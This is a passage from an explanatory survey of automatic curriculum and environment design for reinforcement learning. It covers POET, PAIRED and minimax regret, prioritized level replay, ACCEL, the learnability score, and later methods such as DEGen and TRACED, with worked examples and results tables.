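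This test is better than the 2019 one because a weak optimizer is a less likely explanation and nobody picked the courses by eye. But every target was still a course that POET had solved, so the design again guaranteed POET a perfect score.

### Warning signs in a run

The number of new courses that the original POET created and solved stopped growing after about 20,000 iterations, because its encoding allowed only a few regular shapes up to a maximum size. Enhanced POET kept adding courses at an almost constant rate and slowed slightly after 30,000 iterations. Wang and colleagues say it slowed because harder courses need more training before they can reproduce, but they did not publish the measurements behind that explanation. They also expect the system to stop once it has tried everything this walker can physically cross. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended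 Environment* (2021) extends POET to also evolve the robot's body. Other researchers have used language models to make the encoding more flexible. *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, lists LLM-POET, where a language model generates the environments, and COvolve, where a language model writes the code for both the levels and the agents' controllers.

A slowdown can also come from the agents. Nasir, Beukman and colleagues (2022), in *Augmentative Topology Agents For Open-Ended Learning*, ran Enhanced POET with 20 active pairs and saw progress slow after about 13,000 iterations. They attribute this to the fixed size of the agents' networks, and a version with half as many units per layer did much worse. When they let the networks grow, the best variant kept finding and solving courses at a steady rate. But that variant also used a different optimizer and transfer rule, and they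 ran each method only twice because a single run took 50,000 to 200,000 processor-hours, so network size may not be the whole explanation. If a run slows down, it therefore makes sense to check whether new candidates still meet the pass mark and how long agents take to reach 200 before blaming the encoding.

A very high rate of successful transfers is another warning sign. The 2020 results suggest that a rate near one half mostly reflects noise rather than a healthy exchange of skills. Each false positive also replaces an agent that was doing just as well and resets the optimizer's settings for that course. Turning transfer off is not a remedy. In their variant, Nasir and colleagues stopped runs with no transfer or with random transfer early because performance was so poor.

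Finally, the agents may remain specialists. Wang and colleagues tested the agents from the first 80 solved courses of an Enhanced POET run on all 80 courses. None could solve most of them, and agents had limited success even on courses older than their own, which were often easier. Such specialists are of little use to someone who needs one robot for unfamiliar ground. Nasir and colleagues found more general ability in their growing networks. Agents from late in a run did much better on unfamiliar courses than agents from early in the run, and the researchers' best method left only 10 percent of 60 courses from the other methods unsolved. But those 60 courses came from close variants of the same algorithm, with the same walker and kind of terrain.

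## Choosing training environments by regret: PAIRED

Dennis and colleagues introduced PAIRED (Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design) in 2020. It runs the student and a second agent on the same level and looks for levels where the student does much worse. Unlike POET, it chooses levels without hand-set score limits, and it trains a single student for the whole range of levels rather than a separate agent for each course.

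### The design problem

Dennis and colleagues start from a standard model of an environment, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and add a set Θ of free parameters. They call the result an underspecified POMDP:

M = ⟨A, O, Θ, S, T, I, R, γ⟩

A, O and S are the sets of possible actions, observations and states. T gives the probability of each next state, I turns a state into what the agent observes, R gives the reward, and γ is the discount factor. Each fixed value θ from Θ turns M into an ordinary POMDP, which is one level. The parameters may also change at every time step, in which case θ is a sequence, such as a series of pushes against a robot.

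Unsupervised environment design (UED) is the problem of automatically choosing θ to produce levels that suit the student's further training. Any solution is an environment policy Λ, a function that takes the student's current policy π and returns a probability distribution over levels. Domain randomization is the special case where Λ returns the same distribution for every π.

### Three rules for choosing under ignorance

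Decision theorists have long studied choices where nobody knows how likely each outcome is. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* gives the example of an ice cream vendor who must order stock before knowing the weather. The first three columns of the table below give the profit in dollars.

| Order | Cold | Warm | Hot | Average | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 250 | 200 | 150 | 200 | 150 | 600 |
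| Medium | 200 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 200 | 250 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 750 | 383 | 100 | 200 |

Under Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, the vendor assumes that all three kinds of weather are equally likely and chooses the order with the highest average earnings, which is the medium one. Wald's maximin rule also selects the medium order, because it has the best worst case. Savage's minimax regret rule selects the large order, because it has the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much more the vendor could have earned with the best order for that weather. With a small order, the vendor forgoes 750 − 150 = 600 dollars on a hot day, while with a large order the vendor never forgoes more than 200.

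In UED, the student's policies correspond to the orders and the levels to the weather. Domain randomization corresponds to Laplace's rule, a teacher that minimizes the student's return to Wald's, and a teacher that maximizes regret to Savage's. Dennis and colleagues prove more generally that, in a finite environment, almost any sensible ranking of deterministic policies amounts to maximizing average return under some Λ. The main condition is that if one policy's worst result is better than another's best, the ranking never prefers the second policy.

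Suppose a teacher has three levels to choose from, and a rival agent has tried them too:

| Level | Student's return | Rival's return | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy level | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Maze | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Unsolvable level | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A worst-case teacher picks the unsolvable level, since no return is lower than 0, and the student learns nothing from it. A random teacher picks among all three, so two thirds of the training goes to levels that teach little or nothing. A regret teacher picks the maze. Once the student also gets 0.8 there, the regret falls to zero and the teacher has to find another level.

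### The PAIRED algorithm

PAIRED trains three neural networks at once. The protagonist is the student, the antagonist is the rival, and the adversary is the teacher that builds the levels. Each round goes as follows:

1. The adversary builds a level. In the maze it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks, one per step.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes on that level.
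3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's mean return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the protagonist to lower the regret, and the antagonist and the adversary to raise it.

On a given level, the protagonist lowers regret by raising its own return, and the antagonist raises regret by raising its own. Dennis and colleagues therefore also tried training both agents on the ordinary maze reward. These agents learned to solve longer mazes than agents trained on regret, probably because regret also varies with the other agent's luck. For the tests on new mazes, however, the researchers used the regret-trained agents.

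The adversary gets the most reward for the easiest level that the protagonist fails and the antagonist solves. In these mazes, an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / step limit). If the step limit is 250 and the protagonist fails two mazes that the antagonist solves in 50 and 150 steps, the regret is 0.82 and 0.46, respectively. The adversary should therefore begin with short mazes and move on to longer ones as the protagonist masters them.

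Using the antagonist's best episode makes the adversary's reward less noisy, but two equally good agents can then produce positive estimated regret. If each scores 0.8 once and 0 three times, the antagonist's best score is 0.8 and the protagonist's average is 0.2, so the estimated regret is 0.6. The adversary can therefore earn reward for levels that both agents solve only occasionally.

The way the adversary builds levels strongly affects what the protagonist learns. In another version, the adversary went through all 169 interior cells in order and chose whether to place the agent, the goal, a block or nothing in each. Protagonists then only learned to solve mazes with a shortest route of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 in the version above. Dennis and colleagues suspect that an untrained adversary of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes, so neither agent learns and the regret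 stays at zero. They advise checking that random choices by the adversary can produce solvable levels.

### What the theorems guarantee

The first theorem in the PAIRED paper concerns the minimax regret rule itself and requires that:

- every return counts as either a success or a failure, and every success is worth more than any failure;
- the returns within each class differ by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure;
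- some policy succeeds on every level where success is possible.

Any minimax regret policy then also succeeds on every level where success is possible. If the gap is C, the policy that succeeds wherever possible has regret below C on every level, because its return is always in the same class as the best possible return. A minimax regret policy's worst-case regret can't be higher, so it is also below C. Failing a solvable level would give it a regret of at least C, so it must succeed on all of them.

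The other two rules lack this property. Suppose one policy scores 75 on each of five levels, and each of five rival policies scores 100 on four levels and 0 on the remaining one, a different level for each rival. If 75 counts as a success, the first policy succeeds on every level. But it averages 75 and each rival averages 80, so Laplace's rule selects a rival, which fails on one level. Wald's rule goes wrong when no policy can do well on one of the levels. It ranks a policy that scores 0 on both of two levels above one that scores 100 on the first and −1 on the second.

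The maze reward does not meet the theorem's conditions. A success earns between 0.1 and almost 1, and a failure earns 0, so the rewards for two successes can differ by almost 0.9, while the lowest reward for success is only 0.1 above the reward for failure. A minimax regret policy could therefore fail in a long maze, where success earns little, if that makes it faster in short ones.

The second theorem connects the rule to PAIRED. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the three networks are at one, and the antagonist and adversary could not raise regret even by changing together, then the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. The extra condition makes the antagonist and adversary act as a single player whose gain is the protagonist's loss, so the classical minimax theorem for two-player games applies.

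Without the extra condition, Dennis and colleagues can only show that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which means little if the antagonist is weak. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* describes such an equilibrium, in which both agents solve one level perfectly and the adversary proposes only that level. If the agents are equally bad at every other level, the adversary gains nothing by switching, and neither agent can do better on the level it already solves. The thesis suggests that random starting weights and noise in the level design seem to prevent this in practice.

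*SPADE* (2026) proves a stronger theorem for a system in which a designer is rewarded for a reasoning agent's regret on the environments the designer gives it. At every equilibrium where each side plays a single fixed strategy, regret is zero on every environment. But the theorem assumes that one policy can be optimal on every environment. A maze agent that sees only a 5-by-5 patch has no such policy, because it can't know the shortest route through a maze it has never seen.

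These equilibrium results don't show that training reaches an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, argue that PAIRED probably doesn't reach one. The proof by Dennis and colleagues treats the game as a finite table of payoffs. In practice, PAIRED adjusts the weights of neural networks in small steps, and the payoff is neither convex in the student's weights nor concave in the adversary's. The minimax theorem doesn't hold for such games, and their training is often unstable. Some games have no equilibrium, even an approximate one. For those, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a "minimax gap", which measures how much the student's regret depends on whether the student or the teacher commits first.

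### Mazes and a hopping robot

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomization and with worst-case training, which drops the antagonist and rewards the adversary for lowering the student's return. They trained five students with each method and gave every student ten attempts at each test maze. These are the success rates on the two hardest mazes:

| Test maze | PAIRED | Worst-case training | Random levels |
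|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% | 0% | 0% |

All three methods did well on simple mazes with few blocks, and PAIRED's lead grew as the mazes got harder. Only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer solvable routes during training. The percentages are uncertain because 18 percent of 50 attempts is nine successes, and one student could have produced them all. The researchers also chose each method's settings using a separate set of mazes that included another labyrinth, so labyrinths were not an entirely new kind of test. Still, students trained on random levels never solved either maze, which fits the earlier point that random blocks rarely form corridors.

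The other experiment used a simulated one-legged hopping robot. The adversary added forces to its joints at every time step, so θ was a sequence of forces. Over the first 300 rounds of training, the researchers raised the adversary's maximum strength from a tenth of the robot's strength to all of it. At full strength, the worst-case adversary made hopping impossible, and the robot's reward stayed at zero for the rest of training. The PAIRED adversary kept the task feasible because it got no reward for forces that also stopped the antagonist. Robots trained with PAIRED then coped better with changes in mass and friction. Worst-case training might have worked with a carefully chosen limit on the adversary's strength, so the advantage of PAIRED here is that nobody has to find that limit.

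### How PAIRED fails in practice

PAIRED normally underestimates regret because it compares the student with an antagonist that is still learning, rather than with the best possible policy for the level. In the three-level example, a maze that both agents could solve after another day of training would score 0, the same as the unsolvable level. The adversary gets no reward for proposing either one, so a weak antagonist limits how hard the curriculum can get.

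Dennis and colleagues tried to strengthen the antagonist by giving the role to whichever agent did best on each level, using either two agents or a larger population. Both versions did worse than ordinary PAIRED, but better than training on random levels and worst-case training. The researchers think this happened because the adversary can't coordinate with an antagonist that keeps changing, and their theorem on minimax regret requires that coordination. The results fit this explanation but don't test it directly.

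Chance can also create regret that training cannot remove. Suppose a level has two long corridors with the goal at the end of one, and an agent can't tell which one it is and doesn't have time to try both. Each agent guesses correctly half the time and receives a return of 0.9 when it does. Over several episodes, the antagonist's best return will nearly always be 0.9 and the protagonist's mean return will be about 0.45, so the adversary can keep receiving a reward of about 0.45 from this level indefinitely. Monette and colleagues discuss the general problem as regret stagnation.

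The adversary also has a hard learning problem. It makes up to 52 placements and then receives a single reward, with no indication of which blocks mattered. Both agents also keep changing, so a design that once earned a high reward may later earn none. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that the adversary often settled on a narrow set of designs before training ended. In one set of maze runs, its mazes became emptier as training went on.

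They saw a different failure in a car-racing game where the adversary sets 12 points that define the track. Early tracks happened to suit the antagonist, and the protagonist never caught up, even though both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same tracks. After about 2 million steps the tracks became much simpler, and after 5 million the protagonist still could not drive simple round tracks that the antagonist handled easily. The adversary proposed easy levels that only the antagonist could solve, as the theory predicts. But the theory also assumes that the protagonist will learn from such levels, and it didn't, so the adversary kept earning regret without making the tracks harder.

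### Repairing the learned adversary

Mediratta and colleagues tested two main remedies. An entropy bonus rewards a network for keeping its choices varied, which should stop the adversary from settling on a few designs too early. Behavioural cloning trains the protagonist to imitate the antagonist's actions as well as to earn reward, and in a two-way version the antagonist imitates the protagonist too. They trained students on mazes with at most 25 blocks and tested them on 12 other mazes:

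| Method | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| PAIRED | 24% |
| PAIRED + entropy bonus | 45% |
| PAIRED + one-way cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED + two-way cloning | 18% |
| PAIRED + entropy bonus + one-way cloning | 59% |
| PAIRED + entropy bonus + two-way cloning | 39% |
| Robust PLR | 64% |

The best version of PAIRED roughly matched Robust PLR, which has no learned adversary and replays the most useful of many random levels. But part of the improvement over plain PAIRED may come from a weak baseline, because Mediratta and colleagues ran plain PAIRED without an entropy bonus, while Dennis and colleagues had already given the adversary one in their transfer tests.

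The best combination also varied by task. In car racing, two-way cloning with the entropy bonus worked best and clearly beat Robust PLR on copies of real Formula 1 tracks. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, the entropy bonus worked best without cloning. Mediratta and colleagues also tried replacing the learned adversary with random edits to earlier levels, but in the mazes this helped less than the entropy bonus. When using PAIRED on a new task, it therefore makes sense to tune the entropy bonus first and add cloning if the protagonist falls behind.

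Monette and colleagues simplify the adversary so that they can prove that training converges. Their method, NCC, keeps a list of levels, and the adversary learns only how often to train on each. If yᵢ is the probability of level i and sᵢ is its score, such as regret, the adversary maximizes

y₁s₁ + y₂s₂ + … + α × H(y)

where H(y) is the entropy of the probabilities and α sets how much variety counts. For a fixed student, and ignoring a small minimum probability that the proof requires for every level, the best choice makes yᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ/α). With regrets of 0, 0.6 and 0 from the earlier example and α = 0.2, the maze gets about 91 percent of the training. With α = 0.6 it gets about 58 percent.

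This objective has a single best y for any student, which makes the game much easier to analyse. If the adversary learns much faster than the student and some other conditions hold, at least one policy during training will be almost stationary, meaning that small changes to its weights barely reduce its worst-case score. This guarantees a form of convergence, but the policy may be far from the best one and need not be the last one in the run. The practical version also departs from the proof by swapping new levels into the list and using a different learning algorithm. In mazes, where the exact regret is easy to compute, NCC did much better than the other methods on the hardest solvable levels. On a more varied set of grid tasks, it did best with a score based on success rates instead of regret, and the proof does not cover that score.

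NCC can only choose among levels that something else has generated. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* that this becomes a serious limit in large environments. Some of their mazes have a locked door and a key. Random generation seldom produces a maze where the agent needs the key to reach the goal, because the agent can usually walk around the door. These useful mazes are even harder to find at larger sizes.

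DEGen keeps a learned generator but builds each level while the student explores it. Whenever the student is about to see cells that don't exist yet, the generator fills them in. It then receives a reward based on what the student does before the next cells appear, which makes it much easier to tell which of the generator's choices mattered. The generator also never builds parts of the maze that the student doesn't see.

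DEGen estimates regret without an antagonist, using the student's own forecasts of its return. If the forecast is high at some point in an episode and the student then does badly, the level probably allowed a better result. An overoptimistic forecast could give an impossible level a high score, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level that the student has never solved. They report that DEGen matched or beat replay methods in small mazes and did substantially better in larger ones. But the zero score also removes unsolved levels that the student could learn to solve. PAIRED misses such levels too when its antagonist is weak.

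## Estimating which levels teach the most: replay, editing and learnability

PAIRED's adversary has to learn to design levels, and it often learns badly. Many later systems instead generate levels at random, let the student try them, score each level by how much the student could still learn from it, and replay the highest-scoring ones. These systems depend heavily on the score they use. Regret is the natural choice, but computing it requires knowing the best possible return on each level, so researchers have had to find substitutes.

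### Prioritized Level Replay

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced the basic method, PLR. It needs no control over the generator, only a way to recreate an earlier level, such as its random seed. Each episode goes as follows:

1. PLR chooses between a new level and an old one. With a fixed set of training levels, the chance of replaying an old one equals the share of the set that the student has already seen.
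2. The student plays the level and trains on the episode.
3. PLR scores the level from that episode and records when the episode took place.

When PLR replays, it picks each old level with probability

(1 − ρ) × P(score) + ρ × P(staleness)

The second term gives more weight to levels that the student has not played for a long time. A level's score is based on the student's last visit, so old scores need refreshing. The first term depends on the level's rank, with a weight of (1/rank)^(1/β). With β = 1, three levels would get 55, 27 and 18 percent of this term's total weight. For the Procgen games, Jiang and colleagues set β to 0.1, which gives the top level more than 99 percent. The variety of levels played then depends on the staleness term and on how quickly the ranking changes.

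The score uses the student's value function V, a learned forecast of the return from the current point in an episode. PLR averages the absolute size of the forecast errors. Jiang and colleagues reasoned that these errors are small on levels the student always solves or always fails, because the outcome is predictable, and should be larger on levels at the edge of the student's ability.

On Procgen, with 200 training levels per game, PLR raised average returns on new levels by 28 percent compared with sampling the training levels uniformly. The improvement was statistically significant in 10 of the 16 games. The paper's headline figure of 76 percent comes from combining PLR with an image-augmentation method that alone gained 30 percent. PLR helped only when it used both scores and staleness. In one set of mazes with locked doors and obstacles, students trained with PLR on 6,000 levels did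 better than students that sampled uniformly from all roughly 4 billion possible levels, though this result comes from three runs.

### Robust PLR and ACCEL

Under PLR, the student also trains on every new random level, before the level has been scored for usefulness. In 2021, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues proposed robust PLR, in which the student plays new levels only to score them and trains only on replayed ones. If half of all episodes go to new levels, robust PLR needs twice as many simulated steps as PLR for the same amount of training.

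Discarding the data from random levels restores the minimax regret guarantee. The theorem behind PAIRED applies only if the student and the teacher have exactly opposite goals. A student that also trains on random levels is partly raising its average return on them, and it may accept a larger worst-case regret in exchange. Without that training, the goals are opposite again, and the student has a minimax regret policy if the two reach an equilibrium. However, the argument assumes that the teacher can find the level with the highest regret and that the score equals regret, neither of which is true in practice.

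ACCEL, introduced in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, adds editing to PLR:

1. It generates random levels, scores them and stores the best.
2. The student trains on stored levels with high scores.
3. ACCEL makes a few random changes to such levels, for example by adding or removing a wall.
4. The student tries the edited levels, and ACCEL stores those that score well.

Difficulty can build up this way over many small edits, as in POET, but with one student instead of a population. Editing brought large savings on POET's walker courses, and it helps most where good random levels are rare. Mead and colleagues tested this on Sokoban, a puzzle where the student pushes boxes onto marked squares. One unreachable box makes a level unsolvable, so most random levels are impossible. ACCEL could take a level that already suited the student and add one more box. Its students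 succeeded in 51 percent of test attempts, versus 36 percent for PLR using the same score.

### Two stand-ins for regret

Most replay systems use one of two substitutes for regret. Positive value loss (PVL) counts how much better the student does than it forecast:

PVL = average over t of max(0, δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …)

where δₜ = rₜ + γVₜ₊₁ − Vₜ is the forecast error at a single step, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later errors count. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the forecast with the best return the student has ever had on that level:

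MaxMC = average over t of (R_max − Vₜ)

If γ and λ are both 1, the sum inside PVL is the return from that point minus the forecast. The made-up mazes below all have a best possible return of 0.9, and for simplicity the forecast stays constant during an episode.

| Maze | Student's return | Forecast | True regret | PVL | MaxMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved half the time | 0.8 or 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
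| Always solved, poor forecast | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |

PVL ranks the second maze first, although the student has almost nothing left to learn there. Mead and colleagues point out that PVL gives high scores to outcomes that are better than expected, while a hard level usually produces outcomes that are worse. MaxMC ranks the first two mazes correctly, but a pessimistic forecast inflates its score on the mastered maze too. MaxMC also can identify a hard level only after the student has made at least one good attempt, and Mead and colleagues say it suits only tasks where all the reward comes at the end. Both scores are zero for the third maze, where regret is highest.

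### What the stand-ins turned out to track

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) compared these scores with how often a student solved each level in JaxNav, a simulator of wheeled robots that steer towards a goal using laser range readings. They used the best student from their PLR runs and 2,500 random levels, spread evenly over ten bands of success rate from 0 to 1.

MaxMC did not correlate with whether a level was at the edge of the student's ability, and it rose slightly with the success rate. PVL correlated weakly with the useful levels, but it varied so much that levels the student had already mastered often scored just as high. Rutherford and colleagues suspect both scores do poorly because a robot that sees little of its surroundings can't predict its return well. The second maze in the table above shows how this could happen.

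The paper's abstract says that practical approximations correlate with success rate and not with regret. This claim is broad, given that the analysis covered one trained student in one environment and the correlation with MaxMC was slight. A further experiment better supports the view that the estimates are at fault. Rutherford and colleagues trained students on only solvable levels, using a score of 1 − p, where p is the success rate. On such levels this score is close to true regret, and it did as well as their own method in single-robot JaxNav. When they also allowed impossible levels, the score performed poorly because it ranked those levels highest.

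### The learnability score

Rutherford and colleagues' own method ranks levels by the learnability score, p(1 − p), where p is the chance that the student succeeds and so has a good example to learn from, and 1 − p is how much it could still improve. The formula comes from Tzannetos and colleagues, who proved for two simple learning settings that choosing the level with the highest score gives the largest expected improvement at each step.

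| Success rate p | Learnability p(1 − p) | Regret if solvable, 1 − p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

The two scores differ most on levels that the student never solves. Learnability is zero for all of them, which rules out impossible levels but also solvable ones that are still too hard. The system has to rely on the student improving at other levels until the student sometimes solves the hard ones.

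Sampling for Learnability (SFL) applies the score as follows, with its default settings:

1. Generate 5,000 random levels and run the student on each for 2,000 steps.
2. Calculate p(1 − p) for each level and keep the top 1,000.
3. Make 50 training updates, each on 256 levels. Half come from the 1,000 and half are new random levels.
4. Discard the 1,000 and start again.

Step 1, the search for levels, takes 10 million simulated steps. The 50 updates take about 6.6 million if each level in an update runs for 512 steps, as in JaxNav, so the search needs more simulation than the training. This was practical for Rutherford and colleagues because their simulators run on graphics processors, where updating the network takes longer than simulating. In single-robot JaxNav and XLand-Minigrid, they gave SFL fewer updates to equalize computing time.

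### A worst-case test

The usual tests use a handful of mazes that somebody designed, and these may not represent the levels on which a student fails. Rutherford and colleagues proposed a test that searches for each student's own weak points:

1. Generate 10,000 random levels and make sure that all are solvable.
2. Run the student ten times on each and select the α percent where it does worst.
3. Run it again on those levels and report the average success rate.

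With α = 1, the result is the success rate on the student's 100 worst levels. In finance, the average over the worst α percent of outcomes is called conditional value at risk, or CVaR. The second run matters because a student can fail a level repeatedly by chance. A student that solves a level half the time has a 1 in 1,024 chance of failing ten times in a row, so among 10,000 such levels about ten would look impossible.

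In single-robot JaxNav, all methods had similar average success across the 10,000 levels, but SFL did better on the worst ones for a wide range of α. In standard mazes, most methods performed similarly on the hand-designed tests, but SFL was clearly ahead on the worst levels. SFL also beat PLR and random levels on XLand-Minigrid, a large collection of grid tasks with varying rules. With four robots sharing a map, SFL beat random levels, but none of the PLR and ACCEL variants did.

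The worst-case test improves on testing with a few hand-made mazes, but it covers only what the random generator produces. Random blocks almost never form long corridors, so 10,000 random mazes are unlikely to include a labyrinth. A student could do well on this test and still fail in a labyrinth, so it makes sense to test on hand-made mazes too.

### Regret that training cannot reduce

The earlier two-corridor example is a problem for every score described so far. The student has to guess which corridor leads to the goal, so its regret stays at about 0.45. Suppose the other levels are ordinary mazes where regret is 0.3 but could fall to zero with further training. A teacher that maximizes regret keeps choosing the corridors, and the student never improves on the mazes. The student's policy still satisfies the minimax regret rule, because its largest regret is about 0.45 whether or not it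 improves on the mazes.

*Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) proposes a stricter goal. The student first minimizes regret on the worst levels, which here means guessing evenly between the corridors. The teacher then sets those levels aside, and the process repeats on the rest while the student keeps its behaviour on the earlier levels. This preserves the minimax regret guarantee, and it cannot raise the worst regret on the remaining levels and may lower it. ReMiDi, a proof-of-concept algorithm that implements this process, reduced the problem in experiments.

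Learnability does not solve the problem. A student that guesses between the corridors succeeds half the time, so these levels get the maximum score of 0.25. Rutherford and colleagues limit their method to deterministic tasks that end in success or failure, but the corridor levels can meet both conditions and still force the student to guess, because it can't see which corridor is correct.

### When a curriculum distorts beliefs

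Now suppose the goal is in the left corridor 80 percent of the time in real use. The best policy is to go left, but a student that does so fails whenever the goal is on the right, so regret is high on those levels and the teacher presents more of them. If the goal is on the right in most training levels, the student learns to go right, and it will be wrong 80 percent of the time in real use.

*Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) calls this effect curriculum-induced covariate shift. The simple remedy is to draw hidden facts at their real frequencies and let the teacher control only what the student can see, but then the teacher can't give extra practice on rare cases. The paper's method, SAMPLR, leaves the teacher free to choose and corrects the feedback instead. When the student enters a corridor, the simulator draws the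 goal's position again according to the real odds, given everything the student has observed so far. This requires knowing those odds and being able to restart the simulator from any point.

Whether the teacher's choice is a distortion depends on what the designer wants. A designer who doesn't know the real frequencies may prefer a student that guesses evenly, which is the best choice under the minimax regret rule.

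### Better estimates and better generators

Mead and colleagues replaced PVL and MaxMC with maximized negative advantage (MNA), the forecast-based score that their level generator DEGen uses. If the environment is deterministic and the forecasts are accurate, the best possible return is at least

the maximum over t of (discounted reward up to t + γᵗVₜ)

because the student could have repeated its actions up to the best moment t and then done as well as forecast. MNA subtracts what followed from the highest such value. It does this over windows of different lengths and averages the results along the episode. Suppose the forecast is 0.3 at the start and rises to 0.7 halfway, and the student then runs out of time with a return of 0. Ignoring discounting, the gap over the whole episode is 0.7. PVL with γ and λ equal to 1 would be zero, because the return never exceeded the forecast.

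They tested the scores with PLR, ACCEL and DEGen. The table gives average success over eight runs on hand-designed test levels. The mazes in the middle column require a key to open a locked door.

| Method | Standard mazes | Key mazes | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 76% | 52% | 0% |
| SFL | 88% | 68% | 2% |
| PLR with PVL | 75% | 3% | 13% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 83% | 29% | 36% |
| PLR with MNA | 92% | 84% | 36% |
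| ACCEL with PVL | 87% | 45% | 16% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 86% | 72% | 51% |
| ACCEL with MNA | 91% | 90% | 21% |
| DEGen with MNA | 96% | 93% | 49% |

Changing only PLR's score raised success on the key mazes from 29 to 84 percent, a larger difference than most changes of method produced. But no score was best everywhere, and in Sokoban ACCEL did much worse with MNA than with MaxMC. Mead and colleagues suggest that MaxMC suits tasks where a large share of the solvable random levels are already hard.

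DEGen's advantage on large levels also depends on their size. With 17-by-17 key mazes, DEGen scored 78 percent and PLR with MNA scored 77, but at 21 by 21, DEGen scored 80 percent and PLR scored 43. A DEGen run on the small key mazes took about 26 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 7 for PLR, so DEGen is hard to justify unless random generation is already failing.

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) keeps ACCEL's loop and adds two terms to PVL. The first is a network's error in predicting the student's next observation, added on the grounds that regret also depends on how well the student understands the way the environment works. The second, co-learnability, measures how much the estimated difficulty of the replayed levels falls after the student trains on a given level. After 10,000 updates on mazes, TRACED's average success rate was 22 percent higher than ACCEL's in relative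 terms, and it used 6 percent more computing time.

TRACED reports results at 10,000 updates rather than 20,000 because longer trial runs of both methods became unstable. The results are therefore stronger evidence of faster learning than of a better final student. Co-learnability is also a rough measure, because when the student trains on several levels at once, each level gets credit for the whole improvement.

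Mead et al. and Cho et al. both try to improve the estimate of regret. Monette et al. prove convergence, but their proof doesn't help researchers choose the score.

### Fast simulators and Kinetix

PLR's Procgen runs lasted 25 million steps. Since then, researchers have rewritten many environments in JAX, a library that runs simulations on graphics processors, and Rutherford and colleagues say this has made training hundreds or thousands of times faster. Runs of billions of steps are now routine, so researchers can see whether a curriculum keeps helping as training continues.

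Kinetix (Matthews and colleagues, 2024) is a demanding test of this. Its generator assembles two-dimensional physics puzzles from circles, polygons, joints, motors and thrusters, and students are tested on unseen puzzles that people designed. Small levels have up to 7 shapes and one joint, and large ones up to 16 shapes and six joints. In *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) trained students on Kinetix for 2 billion steps, with five runs per method. Students trained with PLR earned higher returns than those trained on random levels, but performance fell as the levels grew more complex.

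The student showed signs of losing the ability to learn. On large levels, its network weights grew, its internal representations became more alike, and its forecasts no longer ranked situations correctly. Since PLR uses those forecasts to score levels, a deteriorating student can also make its own curriculum worse.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues tried two known remedies without changing how PLR chose levels. Weight clipping keeps each weight in the forecasting network within a fixed range. HL-Gauss makes that network predict probabilities for 51 ranges of return instead of a single number, so that one extreme result disturbs it less. Together they improved results at every level size, though on large levels clipping alone did about as well. In runs on small levels extended to 5 billion steps, ordinary PLR got worse after the first 2 billion, while the stabilized version's returns kept improving.

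The same remedies helped SFL, ACCEL and random levels, which is good evidence that some of what looks like a poor curriculum is a problem with the student. It is weaker evidence about PLR's choices of level. Obando-Ceron and colleagues argue that PLR kept prioritizing large levels the student could not learn from, because PVL stayed high while learnability was low. However, their settings list MaxMC as PLR's score, so a high PVL would not have determined which levels it replayed. They also tested only Kinetix and one learning algorithm, PPO.

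### Choosing a score

These results suggest the following starting points:

| Setting | First choice |
|---|---|
| Clear success or failure, fast simulator, little luck | SFL with the learnability score |
| Slow simulator | PLR with MNA, which needs fewer extra attempts per level |
| Good random levels are rare, but small edits can add difficulty | ACCEL, comparing MaxMC with MNA |
| Large levels where random generation rarely produces a useful one | DEGen with MNA |
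| Graded returns instead of success or failure | PLR with MNA, or the variance of returns |
| Results depend on luck or hidden facts | ReMiDi or SAMPLR, after checking that the problem occurs |

Learnability, p(1 − p), is the variance of a result that is either 0 or 1, so Rutherford and colleagues suggest extending it by using the variance of returns. They did not test this. The evidence behind the table comes mostly from mazes and other small grid worlds, so anyone with a different kind of environment should compare at least two scores.

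That comparison should include training on random levels with the same computing time. In Mead and colleagues' tests, random levels beat PLR with PVL on standard mazes and beat PLR with either PVL or MaxMC by a wide margin on key mazes. Random levels have also become a stronger baseline as training has grown longer. Students trained on them never solved the labyrinth in Dennis and colleagues' experiments, but solved a labyrinth in 51 percent of attempts in Mead and colleagues' experiments, which used almost 4 billion training steps. In Sokoban, students trained on random levels solved nothing, because most of those levels were impossible. Checking what share of random levels is solvable is therefore an easy way to find out whether this baseline could work.

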